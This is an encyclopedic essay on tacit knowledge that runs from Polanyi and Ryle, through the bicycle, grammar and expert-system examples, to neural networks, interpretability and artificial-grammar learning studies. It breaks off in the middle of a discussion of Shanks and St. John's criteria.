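# Tacit Knowledge: Skill That Cannot Be Put into Words, in People and in Trained Machines

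## Skills their owners cannot explain

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone or something does but that its possessor cannot fully state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Budapest-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) quotes from a book of the 1960s. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that its possessor can state, or keeps as a statement to consult when needed, such as a phone number or a recipe on a card. Recognising a face, riding a bicycle and speaking one's native language all depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

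Most people can pick out a friend in a crowded station. If asked how, they mention the hair, the glasses, perhaps the nose, but that description would fit thousands of strangers. They usually see the face as a whole, without paying attention to its parts.

*Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (Åström, Klein and Lennartsson, 2005) quotes Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop with his brother Orville. Wright had asked dozens of riders how they turn left, and none got all the facts right at the first attempt. Nearly all said that they turn the handlebar to the left. When Wright pressed them, some agreed that they first turn it a little to the right, and turn it left only once the bicycle is leaning left. The small turn to the right, called counter-steering, moves the wheels to the right from under the rider, so the bicycle leans left, as it must to go round a left-hand bend. A rider can often get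 enough lean by shifting the upper body, but a fast change of direction requires counter-steering.

Staying upright has a rule too. In the simplest model that Åström and colleagues give, the rider steers into every lean, turning the front wheel by *k* degrees for each degree of lean. The bicycle then stays up if and only if

*k* > *bg*/*V*²

where *b* is the distance between the wheels' points of contact with the ground, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *V* is the speed. For a bicycle with *b* of one metre, this comes to about 1.6 degrees of steering per degree of lean at 2.5 metres per second, and about 0.4 at double the speed. Children learn to ride without ever hearing of such a formula. (The model leaves out the angled front fork, which on a real bicycle turns the wheel into the lean unaided. Some of what looks like the rider's skill belongs to the bicycle.)

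Grammar is another example. The English plural ending has three forms. It is an extra syllable after hissing or buzzing sounds, as in *glasses* and *watches*, an *s* sound after other voiceless consonants, as in *cats*, and a *z* sound after everything else, as in *dogs*. Many fluent speakers have never noticed that *cats* and *dogs* end differently. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko (1958) tested whether children have this rule by using words they could not have heard before. She showed children aged four to seven a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug, then showed them two and let them finish the sentence "There are two ...". 91% of the children correctly said *wugs*.

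Berko was careful about how much that proves. English does not allow an *s* sound straight after a *g*, so a child who knows only that some hissing sound goes on the end will get *wugs* right anyway. Invented words such as *kra* and *lun* are a harder test, since either an *s* or a *z* sound could follow them, and 79% and 86% of the children got those plurals right. Only 36% could say *tasses*, although 91% could say *glasses*. So the children had a rule, but it was not yet the adults' rule, and testing them only on familiar words would have hidden the difference.

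Berko asked the children why certain compound words have the names they have, though she did not ask them to state the rule for plurals. Some children had private theories. They said that breakfast is the meal you have to eat fast before school, and that Friday is the day you have fried fish. One child explained a handkerchief as a thing you hold in your hand while you go "kerchoo", and so did one of the twelve adults in the study, all college graduates. The people who gave these explanations still used the words correctly.

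### Knowing how and knowing that

People can have a skill without being able to explain it, even when someone else can. Wright's riders could turn left, but most could not say how. A control engineer can explain how, but might still be a poor cyclist. Linguists have likewise explained how speakers form plurals. Outsiders can explain little about how people recognize faces, at least in the form of written instructions that would let someone with a ruler find your friend in a station.

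Philosophers draw a related distinction between knowing how and knowing that. *Knowing How* (Cath, 2019) defines knowing how as what you have when you know how to do something, such as dance the tango, solve a certain equation or ride a bike. Knowing that is knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Turin is in Italy.

The modern discussion goes back to *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945), in which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he fails to see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. This is the reverse of the bicycle case, since the opponent has the words but lacks the skill. Ryle concluded that nobody can define knowing how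 in terms of knowing that. Some philosophers still reply that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, but that the swimmer grasps this fact in a practical form which a spectator lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find the notion of a "practical form" obscure.

Knowing how and tacit knowledge overlap, but they are not the same. A cook who can dictate the whole recipe has know-how that is largely explicit. And a speaker's grasp of the plural might turn out to be knowledge of a rule that the speaker cannot put into words. Ryle would have disliked that suggestion. He thought it a "shuffle" to say that a person who reasons well but has never studied logic knows the logicians' formulas "implicitly", since someone could know them all implicitly and still reason foolishly.

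### Rules taken from experts

The question became practical when engineers tried to give machines the skills of specialists. An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying written rules, and in the classic cases its builders got the rules by interviewing specialists. A group at Stanford built one such system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to give advice on infectious diseases. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, reproduces a session in which a user types in a new rule. Under the rule, an organism is probably a bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that does not hold a particular stain), grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. The user rates the certainty of this conclusion at 9 out of 10. The program then prints the rule in tidier English for the user to approve, splitting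 "gram-negative rod" into separate conditions for stain and shape.

Typing in the rules was easier than getting the knowledge from experts, which the group had already found to be the bottleneck with DENDRAL, an earlier program for chemists. A go-between called the knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and had to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions. The hardest stage came first, when the engineer helped the expert lay out the field in a form that a program could use. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the vocabulary an expert uses to explain the subject to a novice is probably inadequate for solving problems at a high level.

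After that, the expert and the engineer worked in a loop. The expert proposed new rules or changes to existing ones. The engineer entered them and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and they discussed any problems. Then the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and they started again. The MYCIN group came to see the slowness of this loop as a key problem in building an expert system. Contrary to the group's assumption, some experts needed to see similar rules before they could write a new one, largely because they found it hard to put a number on how certain its conclusion was. They could rank a piece of evidence as stronger than some and weaker than others, but they could not readily give it a number.

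Reprogramming took much of the time, especially in the early years, so tacit knowledge does not account for all of the delay. Still, the loop relied on experts to recognize when the program's advice on a case was wrong, which they could do more easily than write rules.

*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods in use, found that system builders were often inclined to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems. An engineer who took Wright's riders at their word would program a robot cyclist to turn left by pushing the handlebar left. In a simulation by Åström and colleagues, a steady push of that kind takes the bicycle left for a moment and then to the right. They attribute a significant number of motorcycle accidents to novices who fail to counter-steer. When a car appears from the right, such a rider pushes the bars left to get away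 from it, and the motorcycle goes into the car.

This labour produced a program that people could read. An expert who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could call up the reasoning behind it, find the faulty rule and correct it. The group regarded this as necessary for building such systems, because the programs improved through criticism from people who did not know the code.

### Weights adjusted on examples

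*Knowledge Engineering* also mentions, for completeness, that a program might learn from large stores of recorded cases, such as hospital records, which would make much of the interviewing unnecessary. The MYCIN group did not try this with MYCIN. Learning from examples has since become the usual way to build an AI system, and the system is usually a neural network.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). If the numbers 2 and 3 arrive on connections with weights 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.7. The numbers the units compute this way are the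 network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations are different for each input.

Training sets the network's weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss function scores how far that output is from the desired one. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well, though nobody has written down a rule for doing it.

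A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it should assign "be" a high probability. To write, it adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the computation. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, often uses trillions of words. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers typically fine-tune it on sample requests with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked.

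Nobody teaches such a model the rule that English verbs agree with their subjects. To test whether it has learned the rule, researchers use a method rather like Berko's. They give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The subject is plural, but the nearest noun is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly favor "is" here, though it would get many ordinary sentences right. Millière and Buckner judge from a large body of such tests that modern language models are sensitive to sentence structure, including links between words that are far apart.

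In a test of this sort, called an evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks and score what it does. A high score can be misleading if the training data included the test questions, or if the model relies on a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers. Something unrelated to the skill can also lower a score, making the model seem less capable than it is.

The other way to find out is to look inside the network. Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. A standard tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's activations. For verb agreement, researchers might collect activations from many sentences, label each "singular subject" or "plural subject", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe sorts those well, the activations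 contain the information, but the network may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see what changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing the information about grammatical number made a model worse at agreement. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe would be.

### Why asking is not enough

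A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask for the rules behind it, and the program displayed the rules that had produced the advice. Those rules might be bad, but the doctor could dispute the actual basis for the advice. A language model will also give a fluent explanation when asked, but it generates that explanation the way it generates any other text, by predicting one token at a time from the same weights. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the explanation describes how the model arrived at its earlier answer. The explanation could be accurate, or it could be wrong in the same way as the riders' account of turning left, which sounded sensible and came from people who were good at the task.

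Suppose a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, and the model has learned to rely on a faint mark that one clinic's machine leaves on its images, because that clinic sees the sickest patients. The model will score well on images from the clinics it was trained on, but it will start making mistakes when that clinic replaces its machine. If a doctor asks for its reasons, it may list the textbook signs of disease, since its training text is full of them. People who depend on a system that cannot state its rules therefore cannot check it by asking. They have to find the rules by choosing test cases that would expose a wrong one or by examining the system's activations.

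The first question is what unstated knowledge is. A rider's balance, a speaker's grammar and Ryle's chess player suggest rather different answers, and one account may not fit them all. The second question is whether a trained network can have such knowledge, which depends partly on whether it can follow a rule or can only behave as the rule describes. The third is how to find out, given that self-reports from people and models may be wrong.

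## Polanyi's account of tacit knowing

Polanyi came to his theory by asking how scientists make discoveries. Scientists have no rule for deciding which idea is worth pursuing, and they have often succeeded by going against the accepted rules of method. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) took ordinary perception as his model of discovery. He thought a discoverer sees a pattern in nature much as anyone sees an object, except that most people would miss the pattern.

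### From clues to things

If you move your hand about in front of your eyes, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, but you see one hand that stays the same. Polanyi's explanation is that you take a great many clues into account without noticing them. They come from the rest of the scene, your eye muscles and the balance organ in your inner ear. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. This happens because the paper hides the surroundings, which you normally see from the corner of your eye and rely on without paying attention to them.

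Polanyi calls your awareness of the finger focal and your awareness of the surroundings subsidiary. Focal awareness is of what you attend to, and subsidiary awareness is of what you rely on while attending to something else. Some subsidiary clues are marginal, meaning you could look at them directly, like the objects behind the paper. Others are subliminal, like the contraction of your eye muscles, which you cannot feel though it affects what you see.

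His best-known example is a person feeling their way with a stick, as a blind man does. A beginner feels the stick jerk against the palm. With practice the jerks seem to go away, and the person feels the tip of the stick touching things. The hand still gets the same knocks, and the person still relies on them, but now attends to the far end of the stick. Polanyi calls the thing relied on the proximal (nearer) term and the thing attended to the distal (farther) term. In tacit knowing we always attend *from* the proximal term *to* the distal one.

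With a stick, the proximal and distal terms are literally near and far, but with a face they are in the same place. The face's proximal term is the eyes, nose and mouth as you would see them one at a time, and its distal term is those same features seen together as somebody you know.

Polanyi calls the step from clues to thing "integration", and this is what he means by "tacit knowing". Integration changes how the clues appear to us. We feel a knock on the palm as a wall two feet away, and we hear a string of sounds as a word. For Polanyi, the meaning of the clues is what they jointly indicate, so the meaning of the knocks is the wall.

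You can also undo an integration. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) tells the reader to say "table" twenty times while attending closely to the sound and the movements of lips and tongue. The word gradually stops meaning anything, because you are attending to the sound itself rather than from the sound to the table, as you do in ordinary speech. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself in the same way, because he is no longer attending from the movements to the music.

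Polanyi concluded from such cases that nobody can rely on a thing and attend wholly to it at the same moment. He softened this principle in both papers, admitting that meaning hardly ever disappears completely. Taking a performance apart can even improve it if the performer then puts it back together, which is roughly what happens in a piano lesson.

Polanyi also uses the term "dwell in", which matters for what he later says about machines. We know our own bodies almost entirely by relying on them to deal with other things. When someone masters the use of a stick, they rely on it in the same way, and Polanyi says that they "dwell in" it. He extends the idea to language, scientific theories and other people, whose minds we know by dwelling in their actions. A chess student who plays through a master's games is trying to dwell in the master's thinking.

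### The shock syllables

Polanyi believed that psychologists had confirmed his account in the laboratory. Around 1950, Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. According to Polanyi, the subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of these syllables appeared, but could not identify the shock syllables when questioned. Lazarus and McCleary called this "subception". Polanyi saw it as a simple case of tacit knowing, in which the subjects attended from the syllables to the coming shock and could report only the shock.

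As Blake (2020) describes the method in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, the result is less like recognising a face. The experimenter first pairs the shock with stimuli the subject can see clearly, until the stimuli alone produce a bodily reaction, such as a change in the skin caused by sweating. The experimenter then makes the stimuli very hard to see, asks the subject to name each one, and checks whether the skin still reacts when the subject gets the name wrong. Lazarus and McCleary found that it did, more strongly for the shock syllables than for the others. So the subjects may have known perfectly well which syllables brought shocks, even though they could not say which one had just flashed past.

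Charles Eriksen, an American psychologist, challenged the result in 1956. Lazarus replied the same year, and in 1960 Eriksen published a survey of the field. According to Polanyi, Eriksen ended the controversy in that survey by accepting the experiments as evidence of subception. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Blake quotes from the survey, in which Eriksen found "no convincing evidence" that people can respond differently to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words.

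Part of the problem is that a wrong answer does not show that the subject saw nothing. Suppose a subject catches the first two letters of a syllable and narrows it down to two candidates, one of which had been followed by shocks. Forced to name one, the subject may pick the wrong one while their skin reacts to the possibility of the other. The skin response would then seem to reveal knowledge that the subject lacked, even though the response and the answer were based on the same partial glimpse.

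Eriksen showed how this can happen in a related experiment, which Blake also describes. In 1958 the psychologist N. F. Dixon had flashed twelve words too dimly and briefly for anyone to read and asked people to guess them, and no guess was correct. A week later the same people matched their old guesses to a list of the twelve words better than chance, and Dixon concluded that they had perceived the words unconsciously. Eriksen and a colleague repeated the study and got the same result. But they added controls, including upside-down words, which suggested that people had seen some features of the words, such as the number of letters, and that this was enough to explain the matches.

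Eriksen did think it likely that cues strong enough to be seen often direct behaviour without the person being aware of them, which is close to what Polanyi needed. His examples were the perception of depth and of constant size. The pinhole works on cues of this kind. Polanyi said that he would not have relied so heavily on subception if he had not already established the structure of tacit knowing from other evidence, so losing the shock syllables weakens his theory only to a limited extent.

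An experiment by Cohen and colleagues (1954), which Adams (1957) reports in a review of such studies, fits his description better. Forty male patients each saw 80 cards with a verb and six pronouns and made up a sentence from each card. The experimenter said "good" whenever a sentence began with "I" or "we". These openings rose from 44% of the first twenty sentences to 64% of the last twenty, while in a control group they went from 43% to 41%. When questioned at the end, the patients showed no awareness of the link between their choice of pronoun and the word "good", although both were easy to notice. However, a few questions at the end of a long session might miss something that a patient had briefly noticed.

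### Why no knowledge is wholly explicit

Up to this point Polanyi has argued that people have a good deal of tacit knowledge. He also made the much stronger claim that explicit knowledge could not exist without it. The argument draws on his 1966 paper and on notes that he wrote in 1949, which Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, published from the archives. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A statement, such as a rule or an instruction, guides people only if they understand it and can apply it to the case in front of them.
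2. People can do this well or badly, so it takes knowledge.
3. If this knowledge were explicit too, it would consist of a further statement, such as a rule for applying the first rule. By step 1, people would have to understand and apply that one as well.
4. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before acting.
5. So at some point people apply a statement using knowledge that they do not consult as a statement, and this knowledge is tacit.

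Polanyi concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

Polanyi has good examples for the first step. Someone who has never seen a car could learn a driving manual by heart and would still have to work out which pedal was which and then practise. People who put on spectacles that swap left and right blunder about for days, though they know exactly what correction to make. Knowing the formula for balancing a bicycle likewise doesn't enable someone to ride one. For the third step, Polanyi's 1949 notes quote Kant, who held that a rule for applying rules would again require judgement, and that judgement is a talent one can practise but not be taught. Polanyi also mentions attempts in France and Switzerland to make judges apply the law without discretion, where interpretations grew up around the legal codes anyway.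 Wittgenstein made a similar regress argument about interpreting rules.

The second step is open to question. A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition without further rules for applying them, because its circuits are built to add. Perhaps the regress stops in people because their nervous systems simply work that way too. Polanyi would still have to show that this final stage counts as knowledge. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* that Blum quotes, he answers that a formal system calculates or proves anything only with "unformalized supplements" from its user, who has to know what the symbols mean and accept that a proof proves something. That is plausible for a calculator, which doesn't understand its own display, but we learn less from it about what happens when the user applies the rule.

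Even if every step is sound, the regress argument shows only that people cannot consult a rule at every stage of what they do. It does not follow that there is a particular stage nobody could describe. A judge who settles a case by instinct might later write down the principle, and the regress would only mean that the judge then had to apply the written principle by some other means.

### Ryle's regress

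Ryle had also used a regress, against the view that doing something intelligently means first consulting a proposition about how to do it and then acting on it. Consulting a proposition can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. A chess player can, for example, stupidly consult the right maxim at the wrong moment. If consulting a proposition intelligently required consulting another one first, and that one another, no player would ever get to make a move.

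The two arguments have the same structure, but Ryle and Polanyi drew different conclusions. Ryle wanted to eliminate the hidden operation that was supposed to precede an intelligent act. Polanyi kept a hidden operation, integration, and denied only that it consists in consulting statements. He rejected Ryle's claim that the workings of a mind are the mind. He wrote that we know a mind by attending from its workings to what they jointly mean, so Ryle's claim is like saying that the word "table" is a table.

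In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and reply to Ryle's regress argument. The argument's first premise, as they read it, is that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whoever uses knowledge of a fact first contemplates that fact. If knowing how is knowledge of facts, these premises imply that every act requires an act of contemplation, which requires another, and so on.

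Stanley and Williamson argue that no single reading makes both premises true. People digest food without knowing how to digest it, so the premise about doing things holds only for intentional actions. The regress therefore continues only if contemplating a fact is also an intentional action. But people constantly use what they know without intentionally contemplating anything. Stanley and Williamson take an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, in which someone who turns a doorknob and pushes uses the knowledge that doors open that way without needing to say so, even silently.

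This is a good reply to Ryle, at least as Stanley and Williamson present him, but it mostly doesn't affect Polanyi's account. He could agree that people act on facts without consulting them, since that is close to his own conclusion. The example of the person at the door is still a problem for him, because that person could immediately give a correct answer if asked how the door opens.

### Not attending and not being able to say

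Polanyi often argues that because we are not attending to something, we cannot tell what it is. His own examples show that this does not follow. A person using a stick can stop and describe the knocks against the palm. Anyone can put down the pinhole paper and name the furniture behind it. The pianist who froze when he attended to his fingers could probably write out the fingering. Polanyi's principle implies only that people cannot describe these things while relying fully on them, and they can easily do so a minute later.

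Polanyi's reply is that once you look at a clue, it is no longer the clue you were using. Feeling a knock in your palm is a different experience from feeling a wall at the end of a stick. Polanyi imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain as the man looks at something. The physiologist still does not see what the man sees, just as someone studying the optics of a telescope does not see the moons of Jupiter. That is true, but you can describe a clue without having the experience of using it. The physiologist could say which clues the man relies on and how much each one contributes, which the man himself cannot do.

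So the inability to state something needs a separate explanation, which Polanyi's theory provides only in certain cases. Polanyi distinguishes subsidiary awareness from unconsciousness. He says it ranges from full consciousness, as in a skier who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, down to levels that consciousness cannot reach. He cites an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to switch off an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch they could not feel. The researchers could detect the twitches only by amplifying their electrical signal a million times. A person cannot describe such a twitch however hard he attends to it. Subliminal clues therefore support the claim that we cannot tell, unlike the stick and the repeated word, which support a claim about attention.

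Polanyi seems to have held two views on those subliminal clues. In 1966 he was willing to count even traces in the brain among the things we attend from. But the philosopher Marjorie Grene, who knew him well, recalled a discussion with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing artificial intelligence, in which Polanyi insisted that we are always tacitly aware of our clues and rejected the idea that they could be unconscious. Lowney (2026), who reports her account in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, tries to reconcile the two positions by separating what a conscious mind relies on from what the body does on its own. If Polanyi's spoken view is right, the theory does not cover Hefferline's twitches, or anything that goes on inside a machine unless the machine is aware of something.

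### What motion studies can find out

Polanyi's own concessions raise another difficulty. He grants that motion studies, in which researchers record a skilled performance and break it down into elementary movements, identify some of the movements in a skill and can help in training. He also grants that it may be possible to find out how cyclists keep their balance. So it seems that people can put this knowledge into words.

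Polanyi's first answer is that the cyclists knew how to ride before anyone did the study, and could not tell how they did it. This is correct, and it is enough to show that people know things they cannot tell. It also means that whether knowledge is tacit depends on who has it and when, so the claim would stay true even if researchers eventually wrote down everything that every cyclist does.

Polanyi argued that motion studies are always incomplete, because someone who has learned the separate movements of a skill must still discover how to put them together. Similarly, when a teacher explains a word by pointing at examples, the pupil has to grasp what the examples have in common. These cases show that a description does not give its reader the skill, but they do not show that the description leaves anything out, since even a perfect account of swimming would not keep a non-swimmer afloat.

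Polanyi found stronger evidence in how people recognise faces. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could put together a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when shown photographs of Harry Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about. This is good evidence that the descriptions available at the time missed a lot, though it cannot rule out better ones.

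Polanyi's most careful argument on this point uses an illusion. The psychologist Adelbert Ames built a crooked room that looks normal from one spot. A viewer at that spot sees a boy in one corner as taller than a man in the other. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had described perception as unconscious reasoning. On that account, the viewer might reason that rooms are rectangular, so the boy must be taller. Polanyi points out that the viewer could just as well reason that boys are shorter than men, so the room must be crooked. Both inferences are equally logical, so logic does not explain why the viewer sees a normal room. Polanyi attributes this to the combined influence of thousands of ordinary rooms the viewer has seen, few of which the viewer could recall. If the viewer taps the walls with a stick, the clues accumulate until the room looks crooked.

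This is a fair objection to reasoning with fixed premises, but it is weaker against reasoning with probabilities. As Blake mentions, researchers now often frame Helmholtz's idea as Bayesian inference, which weighs each hypothesis by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence. Past experience of rooms and taps on the wall could both enter such a calculation as numbers, and the result could favor one hypothesis over another. Polanyi was right that a rule like "rooms are rectangular" leaves out the weighing, but the weighing may still have an exact description.

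Polanyi also says that a fully formalised art would become a set of mathematically prescribed operations and no longer be art. That may be a reason to hope that nobody succeeds in formalising one, but it has no bearing on whether somebody could.

### Machines in 1949

On 27 October 1949, Polanyi joined the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman and several brain scientists at the University of Manchester to discuss whether a machine could represent the mind. In his prepared notes, Polanyi assumed that a computer can do exactly what a formalised logical procedure can, meaning one that handles symbols according to exact rules. He argued that no machine can have judgement because judgement cannot be reduced to such rules.

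He also appealed to the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A mathematician who reflects on the proof can see that one of these statements is true, add it to the axioms, and repeat the process for the enlarged system. Polanyi thought that only a mind could do this. Newman answered that the new statements come from a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. Where Polanyi's typescript claims that our minds are not bound by the limits of formal languages, an unknown reader has written: "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

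According to the minutes, Polanyi then said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could find the program inside even quite a simple machine by examining it, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

Polanyi did not change his mind. In his 1962 paper he explained that operational principles make something a machine, and that an inventor can write these down in a patent. You cannot tell from physics and chemistry that an object is a steam engine or that it has broken down, since the same laws hold for an engine and a heap of scrap. To recognise an engine you have to know what it is for, which its makers can state. In 1966 he rejected cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, because he thought it assumed that thinking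 consists of operations that someone could identify explicitly and a computer could copy. He added that we would be right to deny thought and feeling to a machine however perfectly it imitated their outward signs.

### Neural networks and Polanyi's readers

Nobody writes down the operational principles that make a trained neural network good at its task. Polanyi's readers disagree about how this affects his theory. Lowney, a philosopher who writes on Polanyi, calls the recent progress of AI "a strong validation" of it. He argues that while computer scientists were building systems out of symbols and rules, Polanyi was describing something like a neural network, in which many inputs that mean little alone combine into a meaningful output. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) adds that training resembles practice. A martial artist repeats a punch until the body learns the movement, and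 a network adjusts its weights over many examples. He also compares the interconnected units between input and output, whose functions programmers cannot readily identify, to clues that a skilled person cannot specify. He concedes that Polanyi underestimated the early work on neural networks.

The sociologist Harry Collins draws nearly the opposite conclusion from what machines can do. As Lowney presents his view, a machine that rides a bicycle shows that riding could always be explained, since we can take the machine apart and explain how its parts produce the result. For Collins, bodily skill is no more mysterious than what cats, trees or sieves do. He thinks only the knowledge people have as members of a society resists being made explicit, and even that only to a degree.

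Dreyfus said computers would never drive, because driving depends on skills that nobody can write down as the explicit instructions a computer needs. Collins thought that driving in traffic required social knowledge that machines lacked. Computers now drive in traffic. Dreyfus may still have been right that nobody can write the instructions, since engineers get much of the skill by training networks on examples. But he and Polanyi were wrong to think that a computer could acquire a skill only if somebody wrote it down first.

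Whether a network is "specifiable" depends on what one wants specified. Engineers can print out every weight and activation, and anyone patient enough could do the arithmetic by hand. In that sense a network is as fully specifiable as Polanyi said machines are, and Collins has a point. But nobody can tell from the printout which rule the network uses to recognise a face or choose a verb. Turing made the same point about finding the program in a simple machine. Lowney's comparison is apt here, although the person in it cannot describe his own clues, whereas the engineers cannot describe the network's.

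Integration is also less like a network's arithmetic than "validation" suggests. Many things, such as a bathroom scale, combine several inputs into one output. Integration was special for Polanyi because it links two kinds of awareness, and he wrote that its directedness is "necessarily conscious". By that standard, a network has tacit knowledge only if it is aware of something. Lowney largely accepts this. He thinks that networks model tacit knowing without dwelling in anything, because they have no living body and no experience for the words to be about, though he leaves open that a machine might one day be conscious. In discussion questions circulated in reply to his work, the Polanyi Society (2026) returns to the "unformalized supplements" and raises the possibility that the people who use an AI system supply the understanding it seems to have.

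In a note to his paper, Lowney describes asking the chatbot Claude whether Polanyi would have believed that machines could be as intelligent and free as people. Claude said no, arguing that intelligence requires things like tacit knowledge and personal commitment, "none of which are formalizable or programmable". Lowney thought the answer was excellent, but noticed that it treated machines as the rule-following systems of Polanyi's day and left out neural networks, even though Claude is one.

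## How far people can report the rules they use

Psychologists test Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell by measuring how well people do something, asking them how they do it, and comparing the two. Performance is usually easy to measure, but it is harder to find out how much people can report, because someone who fails to state a rule may be unable to state it or may just need a better question.

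### Learning an artificial grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber tried this comparison with a grammar nobody could have seen before, a set of rules for stringing letters together. Here is a smaller one that works the same way. You start at position 1, write one of the letters allowed there, move to the position it leads to, and repeat until you choose to stop at position 4.

| Position | What you may do |
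|---|---|
| 1 | write M and go to 2, or write V and go to 3 |
| 2 | write T and stay at 2, or write V and go to 4 |
| 3 | write X and go to 4 |
| 4 | write R and go to 3, or stop |

This grammar produces MV, MTV, MTTV, VX, MVRX and many other strings. It cannot produce MRV, because R never follows M. It also cannot produce MVX, because X can follow V only when V is the first letter. The second error is harder to see, since MV and VX both occur in strings the grammar produces.

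Reber had people memorise strings from a grammar of this kind. He then asked them to accept new strings that fitted the rules and reject the rest. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, report that the participants sorted 79% of the 44 test strings correctly but could not state the rules. (Scores of around 65% are more typical of later experiments.) Reber called this "implicit learning" and explained it by an unconscious mechanism that extracts abstract rules from examples. The obvious comparison was with children learning their first language.

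People in these experiments can, however, give reasons for some of their judgments. When Reber and a colleague asked subjects to justify their judgments in a 1978 study, the subjects gave reasons for 821 out of 2,000. About 30% of the reasons concerned the first two letters of the string.

### Familiar pairs of letters

Someone can do well on such a test without knowing the grammar. In the small grammar above, only eight of the 25 possible pairs of letters occur. A person who remembers those eight will reject MRV, because MR looks wrong, but will accept MVX.

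Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, found that people make just this kind of mistake. Their subjects were much better at spotting strings that contained an illegal pair than strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order, scoring 22 and 7 respectively on a scale where zero means random responding. They also knew which pairs they had seen. When shown pairs on their own, they rated only 3 of the 25 from training as less familiar than any new pair. A simple model that scored strings by how common their pairs were did as well as the people, except that it did not reproduce their sensitivity to how strings begin and end.

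If so, Reber's subjects could not state his rules because they mostly did not use them. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, tested what people could report about the knowledge they did use. Fifty undergraduates studied strings from a grammar, judged new ones and reported the basis for their judgments. They reported many small, often imperfect rules. For the small grammar above, one such rule might be that a string never starts with R. That rule is true and excludes some bad strings, but it describes little of what makes a string good. Together, the reported rules predicted the students' judgments so well that no significant part was left for hidden knowledge to explain.

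Reber and his colleagues criticised this study the following year. Defenders of unconscious learning can argue that answers to such questions also draw on unconscious knowledge. A student might feel that a string is wrong, look for a reason and pick the right pair without knowing why. In their reply, *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) defended asking students at the moment of judgment rather than later. That makes forgetting less likely, but students could still find a reason after the fact. The reported rules were enough to account for the scores, which is a serious problem for Reber's argument, but students may not have used those rules to judge the strings.

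Some results suggest that people learn more than fragments. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment in which people studied letter strings and then judged sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar. Studying the letters improved their performance by about 5%, although the tunes contained no letter pairs to recognize. But they may have learned something as simple as "the first two items are never the same", and nobody had shown that they were unable to report it.

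### Shanks and St. John's two criteria

Shanks and St. John reviewed experiments of this sort and proposed two criteria for a fair test. Under the information criterion, the experimenter must ask about the information that improved the person's performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the question must bring out all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of.

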